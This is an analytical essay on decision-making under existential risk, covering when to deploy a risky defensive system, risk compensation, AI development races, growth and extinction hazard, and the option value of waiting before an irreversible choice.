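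There may also be a safer way out. If a disarmament treaty and better vaccines could end the danger in 20 years but added a 2% chance of disaster along the way, humanity would have a 96% chance of reaching safety by waiting for them at a background hazard of 0.1% a year. A system that carries a 5% risk today would then be the worse choice, although still much better than doing nothing for ever. A partial remedy that halves the background hazard also roughly halves the one-time risk worth taking to end it.

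Finally, humanity might remain at risk even if an AI does what its makers want. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes several such futures. The AI might make people richer without making them much safer, or speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering. Open Philanthropy suggests that the effect may vary by danger, and that advanced AI might greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons while leaving nuclear weapons as destructive as ever.

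We can extend Binder's formula to cover partial success. Suppose a working system lowers the yearly hazard from d to a constant e. Humanity then dies out eventually either way, so we have to compare expected years of survival instead of the chance of lasting safety. The acceptable deployment risk becomes

q = (d − e) / (r + d).

If the system only halves a hazard of 0.1% instead of eliminating it, the acceptable risk also halves. It falls from 1% to 0.5% when r is 10%, and from 100% to 50% when the engineers cannot make the system safer. If success would not reduce the hazard, they should accept no risk.

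### Actors who fear for their own survival

All these figures use the hazard to humanity, but a government that controls the system may care more about its own survival, or the survival of its ideals. It faces every danger that could kill everyone, plus the wars and coups that could destroy it alone. Its d is therefore higher. Binder suggests that a government under threat of nuclear war might use a figure nearer 1% a year than 0.1%, even in fairly peaceful times. With r at 10% it would accept a deployment risk of 9%, when the best choice for humanity is to wait until the risk falls to 1%. (Individuals face a higher hazard still, because they age, which helps explain why Bostrom, counting only people now alive, finds high risks often worth accepting.)

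If the deployment risk starts at 50%, the government acts after 17 years instead of 39. Humanity's chance of reaching safety is then about 89%, compared with 95% if the government had waited. The government is applying the same rule to its own situation, so it need not be reckless or mistaken about the odds to act this early.

Binder warns that publishing a safety technique can therefore increase the total risk. Suppose the system has a 12% chance of killing everyone, which is too high even for this government. If a new technique cuts that chance to 8%, the government will switch the system on.

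Whether the technique did any harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the risk was going to keep falling by 10% a year, the government would have acted within three years anyway, at a risk of 9%, so the technique made humanity slightly safer. It did harm if the government would otherwise have waited much longer. For example, an unexpected peace treaty two years later might have cut the government's own hazard to 0.1%, and the government would then have waited until the deployment risk fell to 1%. The total risk to humanity, including the background danger over the 25 years before deployment, would have been about 3.4% instead of 8%.

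Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe the same problem for AI companies and call it the "dangerous valley". A company would not release a system that was very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the company would suffer too. But it might release a somewhat safer system whose profits justified the risk to the company but not the risk to everyone else. Safety work that makes the system only that much safer can leave society worse off. Guest and colleagues still support such work and think society can manage the problem.

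### Choosing a more dangerous system

Safety work can also backfire when a developer responds by building something more powerful. *Notes on risk compensation* models an AI company that chooses a level of capability, C, after others have set the level of safety, S. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S). The company values survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It maximizes expected value by setting C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is below k.

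When k = 1, the company deploys nothing at a safety level of 1, and survival is certain. At a safety level of 2, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. At a level of 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance falls to 47%. Each improvement in safety lowers the risk from any given capability, but the company increases capability so much that the total risk rises.

This happens because the model lets the company gain without limit from greater capability. If the company could use a capability of at most 3, doubling safety again to 8 would raise the chance of survival to 69%. *Notes on risk compensation* compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer and did little to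 make pilots careless.

The effect should therefore be strongest where fear of disaster makes people do much less than they otherwise would. One commenter on the post doubts that AI developers are holding back in this way. If they aren't, safety work simply helps. The post's author agrees that there is little restraint now but expects this may change as systems become more powerful and dangerous. According to the post, researchers who measure the effects of safety improvements usually find some benefit.

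Competition can widen the gap between private and collective risk-taking. In Gan's model of three racing AI companies, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three, but each counts only the added danger to itself and hopes to win a prize by finishing early. In one case, better safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the safety improvements Gan considers, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

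The kind of improvement matters as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that become exposed to disaster when their capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race perpetually when disaster risk is low but not when it is high, so making a disaster less likely could restart a race. But restraint is easier to sustain when the safety threshold rises faster, much as a higher r in Binder's model makes waiting more attractive.

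People may also take more risk when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind were more likely to choose it. The setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not measure how willing people are to endanger everyone else.

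Governments can try to bring private decisions closer to what is best for humanity. Guest and colleagues propose licences that would let regulators block a deployment, and better security to stop reckless groups from stealing a dangerous system. They also suggest that companies commit to sharing very large profits, to make a risky release less tempting. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests combining safety work with a legal cap on capability, so that developers cannot use the extra safety to build something more dangerous.

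## Faster technological progress and the total risk of extinction

In Binder's model, the background hazard stays the same until the engineers switch on their system. In practice, a new technology may raise the hazard, as nuclear weapons did, or lower it, as vaccines do. A government that funds or restricts research changes how quickly the world moves from one level of hazard to the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that moving faster towards more dangerous technology often makes extinction less likely overall, even when it raises the risk over the next few decades.

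### Less time at each level of danger

In the simplest model in the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world must pass through three stages before it is safe, and that each takes a century at the present pace. The hazard is 0.1% a year in the first stage, 0.3% in the second and 0.1% in the third. Cumulative risk is then 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the survival probability is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

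If technology advanced twice as fast, the world would spend 50 years in each stage. Cumulative risk would halve to 0.25 and the survival probability would rise to 78%. But the most dangerous stage would begin 50 years earlier, so the chance of extinction within the first century would rise from about 10% to 18%. People who judged the acceleration only by its effect on that century would think it a terrible mistake.

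The general argument replaces time with technology as the thing we add up over. Write δ(A) for the hazard rate at technology level A, and s(A) for the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level. The world takes dA / s(A) years to cross a small step dA, so cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / s(A)] dA.

Each level of technology adds to the total risk, X, an amount equal to its hazard rate divided by the speed at which the world passes through it. As long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through every level once, whatever its speed. Moving faster through any level therefore lowers X, provided X is finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is already certain, so a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. A permanent acceleration might make X finite.

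Under stagnation, by contrast, the hazard rate never falls, so X grows without limit. Returning to a safer period would not help for long if people then followed the same path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

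Even if extinction is certain, it can come early or late. If a stagnant world has a constant extinction risk of 0.01% a year, humanity can expect to last 10,000 years. If further progress leads to a permanent risk of 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 years after reaching that level. The probability of surviving forever is zero in both cases, but most people would prefer the stagnant world. The case for faster progress therefore depends on whether advanced technology eventually makes the world safer.

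### Why wealth might make the world safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they will give up more for safety.

In their model, the technology level A sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they do consume. The rest goes on safety, for example through spending on pandemic detection or by forgoing profitable but risky methods of production. The hazard rate is proportional to

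A^α × x^β,

where α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β how strongly restraint lowers it. The authors assume that β is greater than α, and set α = 1 and β = 2 in a simulation. With those values, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and so does the hazard. There is also a middle course. If x falls to about 71%, the hazard stays where it was and people still consume 41% more than before.

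While people are poor, the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are wealthy enough, the planner begins to do so, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations for this to happen, since the planner in the simulation discounts the future by 2% a year.

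Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption declines as consumption grows. If that value more than halves each time consumption doubles, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive for good. If it exactly halves, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow. If it declines more slowly, the hazard settles at a positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a central estimate from macroeconomics under which each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to about 35% of what it was.

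Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year. With technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, and the probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, humanity would skip the risk it would have run in that decade, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, a proportional gain of 1.1%. On these numbers, a programme that moved all technology ahead by a decade would leave the chance of survival unchanged if it carried a one-time extinction risk of about 1.1%.

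Progress can also be too slow to prevent eventual extinction. If technology grew as a power of time instead of by a constant percentage a year, the simulation's values imply that it would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Extinction would therefore be certain if technology improved by the same fixed amount every year, even if it never stopped improving.

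There is little evidence for the equation behind these results. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* makes the same criticism of an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, noting that the values chosen for its parameters largely determine whether humanity survives, even if people coordinate perfectly. Aschenbrenner warned in that work that catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and the returns to safety research diminish quickly. The same doubt applies to α and β in the later model. If β were below α, the hazard would rise even if all the gains from growth went into safety.

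*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* starts from the same economics but concludes that if societies come to value safety more as they get richer, that is a reason to put safety ahead of faster growth, other things being equal. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, and they say their argument does not support opponents of heavy AI regulation.

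### When going faster adds to the risk

The argument so far concerns an acceleration of everything that affects the hazard. A policy that speeds up only some technologies can have the opposite effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and cut the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². The rest of technology grows as (1 + t)^k and raises the hazard in the same proportion, so the hazard rate is

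(1 + t)^(k − 2).

With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the survival probability is about 14%. If an acceleration raises k to 1.5, the hazard still falls over time, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the survival probability drops to zero. Halting progress in the dangerous technology (k = 0) would give a survival probability of 37%. Extinction is not certain in that case because safety keeps improving while the rest of technology stays the same.

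The effect of a delay therefore depends on what people do during it. In Gan's model of an AI company, merely slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds to the danger from running existing systems and leaves the danger from each advance unchanged. But if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models along the original path, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, with a delay of at most a year. The 8% assumes that safety research is only about as productive as the plan requires. Both figures are based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements.

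Faster progress, however, brings transition risks forward without changing their total. Suppose the future holds ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving them all, whether it runs them over ten years or a hundred. It can lower the total risk only by leaving some of the experiments undone. The economist Charles Jones assumes that risk works this way in his models of dangerous technology.

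Faster progress does add to the total risk if the hazard grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, perhaps because inspectors cannot keep up. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard, each experiment carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, and the chance of surviving all ten falls to 82%. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response can offset this, because a higher hazard leads the planner to restrict consumption further. They add that this may be harder than their model implies, because every safety measure in the model works like monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which covers any number of experiments at once. Many measures are more like protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself.

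The 2024 version concluded that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration is itself a source of danger. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate would minimize total risk. They find that it is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate society does not have to choose between prosperity and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business newsletter, the safest rate can be finite if a hazard rises more than proportionally with experiments, but it stays above zero as long as the present state carries any risk.

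A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Suppose the world would reach safety in 100 years at today's pace of technological progress and faces a constant state hazard of 0.1% a year until then. Experiments add 0.025% a year at today's pace, and this added hazard rises with the square of the pace.

| Pace | Years until safety | Cumulative risk from the present state | Cumulative risk from experiments | Survival probability |
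|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 200 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 81% |
| Today's | 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 88% |
| Twice today's | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Four times today's | 25 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Eight times today's | 12.5 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 81% |

Doubling today's pace gives the lowest total risk in this example, and going eight times as fast is as risky as halving the pace. If the state hazard were only 0.001% a year, the safest pace would be a fifth of today's. The safest pace can therefore be above zero but much slower than today's, which 2PM overlooks when it tells executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". Whether the present pace is too fast or too slow depends on the sizes of the two hazards, which nobody has measured.

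### What a century of safety is worth

Cumulative risk measures how likely humanity is to survive, but not how much survival is worth compared with other things a policy might achieve. The value of survival depends on the dangers still to come. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should often care less about preventing it than they do.

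His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century's danger, it gets the value of this century, then has a 1 − r chance of getting the next one, and so on. The expected total is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. The probability of extinction falls by f × r, so the policy is worth

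f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

The value of halving this century's extinction risk doesn't depend on how high the risk per century is. At 20% a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of value, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which is worth half a century. At 2% a century, survival is worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance by only one percentage point, so the gain is still half a century. The gain stays the same because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future we can expect if we survive. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century.

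By contrast, the model implies that a policy that adds a fixed probability b of extinction causes an expected loss of b × v / r, so the loss is smaller when the future is more dangerous. When b is one percentage point, the loss is a twentieth of a century's value if r is 20%, half a century's value if r is 2%, and ten centuries' value if r is 0.1%.

This does not affect the break-even risk when a policy trades one extinction risk this century for another, because v / r multiplies both. But it can change whether a policy that trades present lives against extinction risk is worth enacting. In the earlier example, a policy saved 34 million expected lives but raised the overall chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It was worth rejecting only if the future beyond the present generation was worth more than 34 billion present lives. Suppose each later century would contain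 10 billion lives, which count as much as present ones. At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries after this one, or 40 billion lives, so the policy is narrowly worth rejecting. At 25%, it can expect three, or 30 billion lives, so the policy is worth enacting. At a constant risk that high, humanity would almost certainly not last long enough to reach Bostrom's 10^16 future lives.

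Thorstad tries several assumptions that make the future more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first, then removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when r is 20%, and 495 times as much when r is 2%. This growth raises the stakes in both cases, but far more for someone who thinks r is low. A policy might also reduce the risk in every century. If r started at 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century, and a permanent cut of 90% would be worth 45 times as much. Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* extends the model to effects that last for only part of the future.

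### A time of perils

Someone who thinks the present is very dangerous can still expect an enormous future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations go through a "time of perils" between acquiring the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curve of rising and falling risk is one account of how such a period might end.

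Thorstad accepts that this would make extinction risk hugely important, as long as the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table uses his model to show the loss from adding one percentage point to extinction risk this century, measured in centuries of value at the present level. The calculation assumes a risk of 20% a century until the perilous period ends.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
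|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 41 | 13 | 1.5 |

If the perils never end, the loss is 0.05. The importance of the same added risk can therefore vary by a factor of 1,600, depending on what happens after the next few centuries. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die however much they spend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

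Believing in a time of perils can be a reason for less caution. A policy that ended the perils a century sooner would remove a 20% risk, which could justify a large one-time risk from the policy itself.

Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect safety anyway. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds their accounts too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. He also argues that even perfect unity between nations would not be enough. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as those countries' governments have now.

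Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but such natural risks make up very little of the total existential risk, which Ord puts at one in six for this century. Thorstad thinks a hostile AI or a group able to infect everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. One reader replies in the online discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that colonists would be hard to infect, since they would live behind airlocks and might have warning from Earth. The distances between stars would give much better protection, but Thorstad expects spreading that far to take many millennia.

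He thinks the economic argument is among the best, and criticizes it in the form of Aschenbrenner's earlier model. In that model, consumption drives the risk, whereas most pessimists fear new technology itself. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but preventing extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands his criticism of the old one. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers the first objection. The second still applies, because their planner acts for the whole world and they concede that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth.

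Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the perils, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Such an authority might itself be an existential catastrophe if it were a tyranny that nobody could remove.

### Replies to Thorstad

Some critics think a safe future is more likely than Thorstad allows. One participant in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* expects cheap detection and sterilization to defeat engineered diseases, and local production to let industry recover after a disaster. Stable institutions, perhaps with AI systems enforcing treaties, might then keep the peace for billions of years. On this view, the world will keep changing until it reaches a stable condition, and a 50% chance that this condition is safe would make the expected future very long.

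Averaging over possible extinction rates preserves much of the extra length because long futures dominate the average. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect about 10 centuries at Stern's rate and about 100 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect about 55 centuries, which is what a constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give. That is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

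The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell goes further, arguing that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Using the table's figures, someone who gives 1% credence to two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.01%, and 99% to perils that never end, should put the expected loss from an added percentage point of risk at about 0.85 centuries instead of 0.05. A credence of only one in 1,600 would double the loss.

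Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) objects that the 1% figure needs an argument. The hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Countless other detailed stories about the future are possible, and most of them must be very improbable, since they cannot all be true. One could as easily imagine a dictator torturing everyone for ages, which would make survival a disaster. Chappell replies below the essay that Thorstad's own starting assumptions also need defending. He finds it extreme to be nearly certain that humanity will not become safe, and points out that people insure their houses against fires they do not expect.

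Thorstad gives a further answer in an interview quoted under Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025). Defenders of the long-term future tend to say that their case would survive losing several orders of magnitude to any one of his objections, but he doubts that it would survive all of them together. His point is weaker against the more modest conclusion that an added extinction risk can outweigh an ordinary benefit without being astronomically bad. A loss of even a few centuries per percentage point of added risk would rule out many policies.

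Another reply is that if humanity is still here in a thousand years, the risk was probably low all along. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and that it is 1% in every century. The average for this century is 10.5%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the 1% risk becomes about eight times as likely as the 20% risk, and the average falls to 3%, although the world has not become any safer.

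But uncertainty of this kind makes it easy to overvalue a policy that reduces risk. A participant in the same discussion warns against combining the large risk reductions in doomed worlds with the long futures of safe ones. In the example, the average future is 52.5 centuries long, and halving this century's risk removes 5.25 percentage points on average. Multiplying these averages gives a benefit of 2.8 centuries. But by Thorstad's formula the benefit is half a century in each of the two worlds, so the true average is also half a century.

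This error can make a harmful policy look beneficial. If a policy halves this century's risk but adds a 1% extinction risk, humanity's chance of surviving the century rises from 89.5% to 93.8%. But the policy gains about 0.46 centuries of expected value in the dangerous world and loses about 0.50 in the safe one. On average it does slightly more harm than good, because it mostly protects a world that would probably have perished soon anyway, while endangering one that had a long future.

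## Waiting, learning and keeping the choice open

In the last example, a policy gained 0.46 centuries of expected value in a dangerous world and lost 0.50 in a safe one. People who cannot tell which world they live in should narrowly reject it. If a study could tell them, they would enact the policy only in the dangerous world, and the policy's expected value would be 0.23 centuries instead of slightly below zero. All of the study's value would come from letting people choose differently in the two worlds, which they can do only if they have not already enacted the policy.

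Binder's engineers waited because their system was getting safer. They might also wait to learn how safe it already is. Economists have known since 1974 how to calculate the value of waiting for information.

### Why acting now has to beat waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities can preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it after learning that the timber is worth more, but they cannot restore a logged forest after learning that it was worth more standing. Logging now therefore has to be better than waiting and choosing later, which is a harder test than being better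 than preserving the forest for ever. The economist Claude Henry reached the same result, also in 1974.

The irreversibility effect requires uncertainty about future benefits, a decision that nobody can undo, and a prospect of learning more, as Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. It makes acting now harder to justify, but some actions are still justified.

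Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how high the bar is, using two periods. Write 1 for acting in the first period and 0 for holding off. Anyone who acts is committed in both periods, while anyone who holds off can still act in the second. The value of acting now, V(1), does not depend on what people learn later, because they have no choice left to make. The value of holding off does depend on what they can do afterwards:

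- Vⁿ(0) is its value if they must act now or never.
- Vᵖ(0) is its value if they can postpone the choice but will learn nothing in the meantime.
- Vˡ(0) is its value if they will also learn the truth before they choose.

The usual measure of a project is its net present value, NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0). The quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has held off:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0).

Traeger adds a simple option value, which is the gain from being able to act later even without learning anything:

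SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0).

Acting now is the best choice only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides gives Traeger's decision rule, which is to act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

In one of his examples, an investment costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so investing now gains 1 on average. An investor who waits to learn which it will be can invest only in the good case, and gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. If value in the second period counts for 90% as much as value now, waiting is worth 1.35 and is the better choice, but it would be the worse choice if later value counted for less than two-thirds as much. In decisions about extinction, later value is discounted by the chance of surviving the wait.

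The quasi-option value is never negative, because people who learn something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves this and stresses that it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about the average outcome has the same reason to wait. Fisher also admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, replaced uncertain future benefits with their average, which leaves out the value of learning.

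### Testing the system first

Suppose the engineers' defensive system has either a 1% or a 20% chance of killing everyone. They think the two are equally likely, and a test would show which is correct. If the system doesn't kill everyone, it ends all other dangers. If they never switch it on, those dangers have an 8% chance of causing extinction, including a 0.5% chance of doing so during the test.

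If they launch now, the survival probability is the average of 99% and 80%, or 89.5%. If they never launch, it is 92%. If they test first, they launch only after a good result, and humanity then survives both the wait and the launch with probability 0.995 × 0.99, or 98.5%. After a bad result they leave the system off, and the survival probability is 92%. Testing first therefore gives an average survival probability of about 95.3%.

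In Traeger's terms, the net present value of launching is −2.5 percentage points. The simple option value is zero, because without the test the engineers would never launch. The quasi-option value is about 3.3 points, the difference between 95.3% and 92%.

In this case, engineers would abandon the system if they could not test it, but if they can, there is an even chance they will use it. When a choice is irreversible and a good test is possible, engineers have a reason to keep the system available as well as a reason not to launch it yet.

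If the background danger were 14% instead of 8%, testing first would give a survival probability of 92.3%, against 89.5% for launching now. Launching now would beat never launching by 3.5 points, and the quasi-option value would be 3.2 points, so engineers who compared only these two numbers would wrongly launch now. They would have left out the simple option value. Even if they waited and learned nothing, they could still launch afterwards, which adds another 3.1 points compared with never launching.

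The table shows how the value of the test depends on the background danger when the risk during the wait is fixed at half a percentage point.

| Background risk if never launched | Launch now | Never launch | Test first | Quasi-option value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.5% | 98% | 98.3% | 0.3 |
| 8% | 89.5% | 92% | 95.3% | 3.3 |
| 14% | 89.5% | 86% | 92.3% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 75% | 89.1% | 0 |

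At a background risk of 25%, the engineers should launch even if the test shows a 20% risk. Since the result cannot change their decision, waiting for it only exposes humanity to danger for longer.

Investors use a related measure developed by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is the value of the best plan when waiting is possible, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. With a 14% background risk, the measure is 92.3 − 89.5, or 2.8 points. Fisher argued that it is equivalent to the quasi-option value, but Traeger shows that the two can differ, as they do here. The investors' measure gives a simpler rule, which is to wait whenever it is positive. Traeger's two numbers can be used to work out how much of the case for waiting comes from learning.

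Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the background risk is again 8% and the test is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. After a good result, the engineers should put the risk from launching at 4.8%, which is low enough to launch. Testing first gives a survival probability of about 93.4%, so the test is worth 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.3. A test that is right less than about two-thirds of the time is worth nothing, because even a good result would leave the estimated risk from launching above 7.5%, and the engineers would do better to leave the system off. The prospect of weak evidence may therefore not justify waiting, even if that evidence addresses the right question.

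A test may also be dangerous, since the most informative way to test a dangerous machine may be to run a smaller version of it. For the engineers, running a perfect test was better than never launching as long as the chance that the test itself would kill everyone was below 3.4%.

The survival probability of 95.3% already includes everything the engineers gain by keeping their choice open, so they should not add anything more for it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns against adding this value as a separate item. It quotes a textbook that describes quasi-option value as "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". The chapter notes that economists have rarely measured it. A study of Costa Rican forests found that quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as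 how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

Launching is all or nothing, but governments often choose how much of a risky activity to allow, and then the case for holding back is less secure. Some economists concluded from work in the 1980s that the prospect of learning would often fail to justify restraint in such cases. Narain and colleagues reply that the conditions those economists relied on are sufficient for learning to justify restraint but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are unusual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds one exception when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

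### Irreversible harm on both sides

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turns the economists' result into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. His 2008 paper compares this to buying land that contains gold. The gold may cost too much to mine today, but the owner can mine it if the cost falls. The engineers in the example accept half a percentage point of background risk in exchange for their option.

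Keeping a choice open sometimes requires acting early. Sunstein cites Judge Richard Posner's argument that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions now would preserve the option of stopping global warming more cheaply later. Governments that waited for better climate science would let the gases build up and lose part of that option. The same reasoning could justify building vaccine factories before anyone knows whether a dangerous virus will appear.

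Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can get the time back. He thinks people who stress irreversibility usually mean one of two other things. The first is the economists' idea that a choice closes off later choices. The second is that the loss differs in kind from other losses, as when a species disappears and no sum of money could truly replace it. He calls such losses incommensurable, but he does not think they are infinitely bad. People take some precautions to protect their children and decline others, for example, without thinking of their children as equivalent to money.

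Many people would describe extinction in this second way. When a government is comparing a risk of extinction with money, the description can help as a warning against treating the end of humanity as another expense. It helps much less when there is a risk of extinction on both sides, because either failure would bring the same incommensurable loss. Even when the comparison is with money, Sunstein concedes that the idea doesn't lead to any particular rule.

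His main warning, which applies to both meanings of irreversibility, is that regulators who prevent one irreversible harm may cause another: "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." A country that burns less coal to limit global warming may build more nuclear power stations, which carry permanent dangers of their own. It will also spend money on equipment and be unable to recover it, which makes the spending irreversible in the economists' sense.

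American courts faced this problem when environmental groups asked them to halt projects. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, but made an exception when halting the project would itself do irreparable environmental harm. Blocking a logging road, for example, could stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

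The engineers also face irreversible harm whether they launch or not. They have reason to test first because humanity has a 199 in 200 chance of surviving the wait with both choices still available. If the test took so long that most of the background danger came during it, they would have much less reason to wait, even though a mistaken launch would be just as permanent.

### When waiting loses

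The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying an action has no benefit if people will learn nothing in the meantime and the action will not improve. It adds that delay often reduces the action's benefits gradually and can sometimes mean missing the moment when it would have worked. A government that postpones a decision "until we know more" should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and which finding would change its mind. If the system were gradually becoming safer, as in Binder's model, the government would have a reason to wait even without a test.

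A high background danger can also make a good test not worth the wait. When never launching carries a 14% risk, testing first is better than launching now as long as less than about 6 percentage points of that risk fall during the test. If 8 points fell during the test, the engineers should launch without it. They would be accepting an even chance that the system is the more dangerous kind, which is hard to defend to anyone who considers only the risk of launching and ignores the risk of waiting.

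Waiting may not keep the choice open, because a pause can become permanent. The specialists may find other work, or the officials who run the pause may never judge the evidence good enough. At a background risk of 14%, the engineers should launch now if the chance that waiting would leave them unable to launch, whatever the test shows, is above 44%. At a background risk of 8%, this possibility matters less because never launching is better than launching now, and a pause that might become permanent still gives them some chance of using the system safely.

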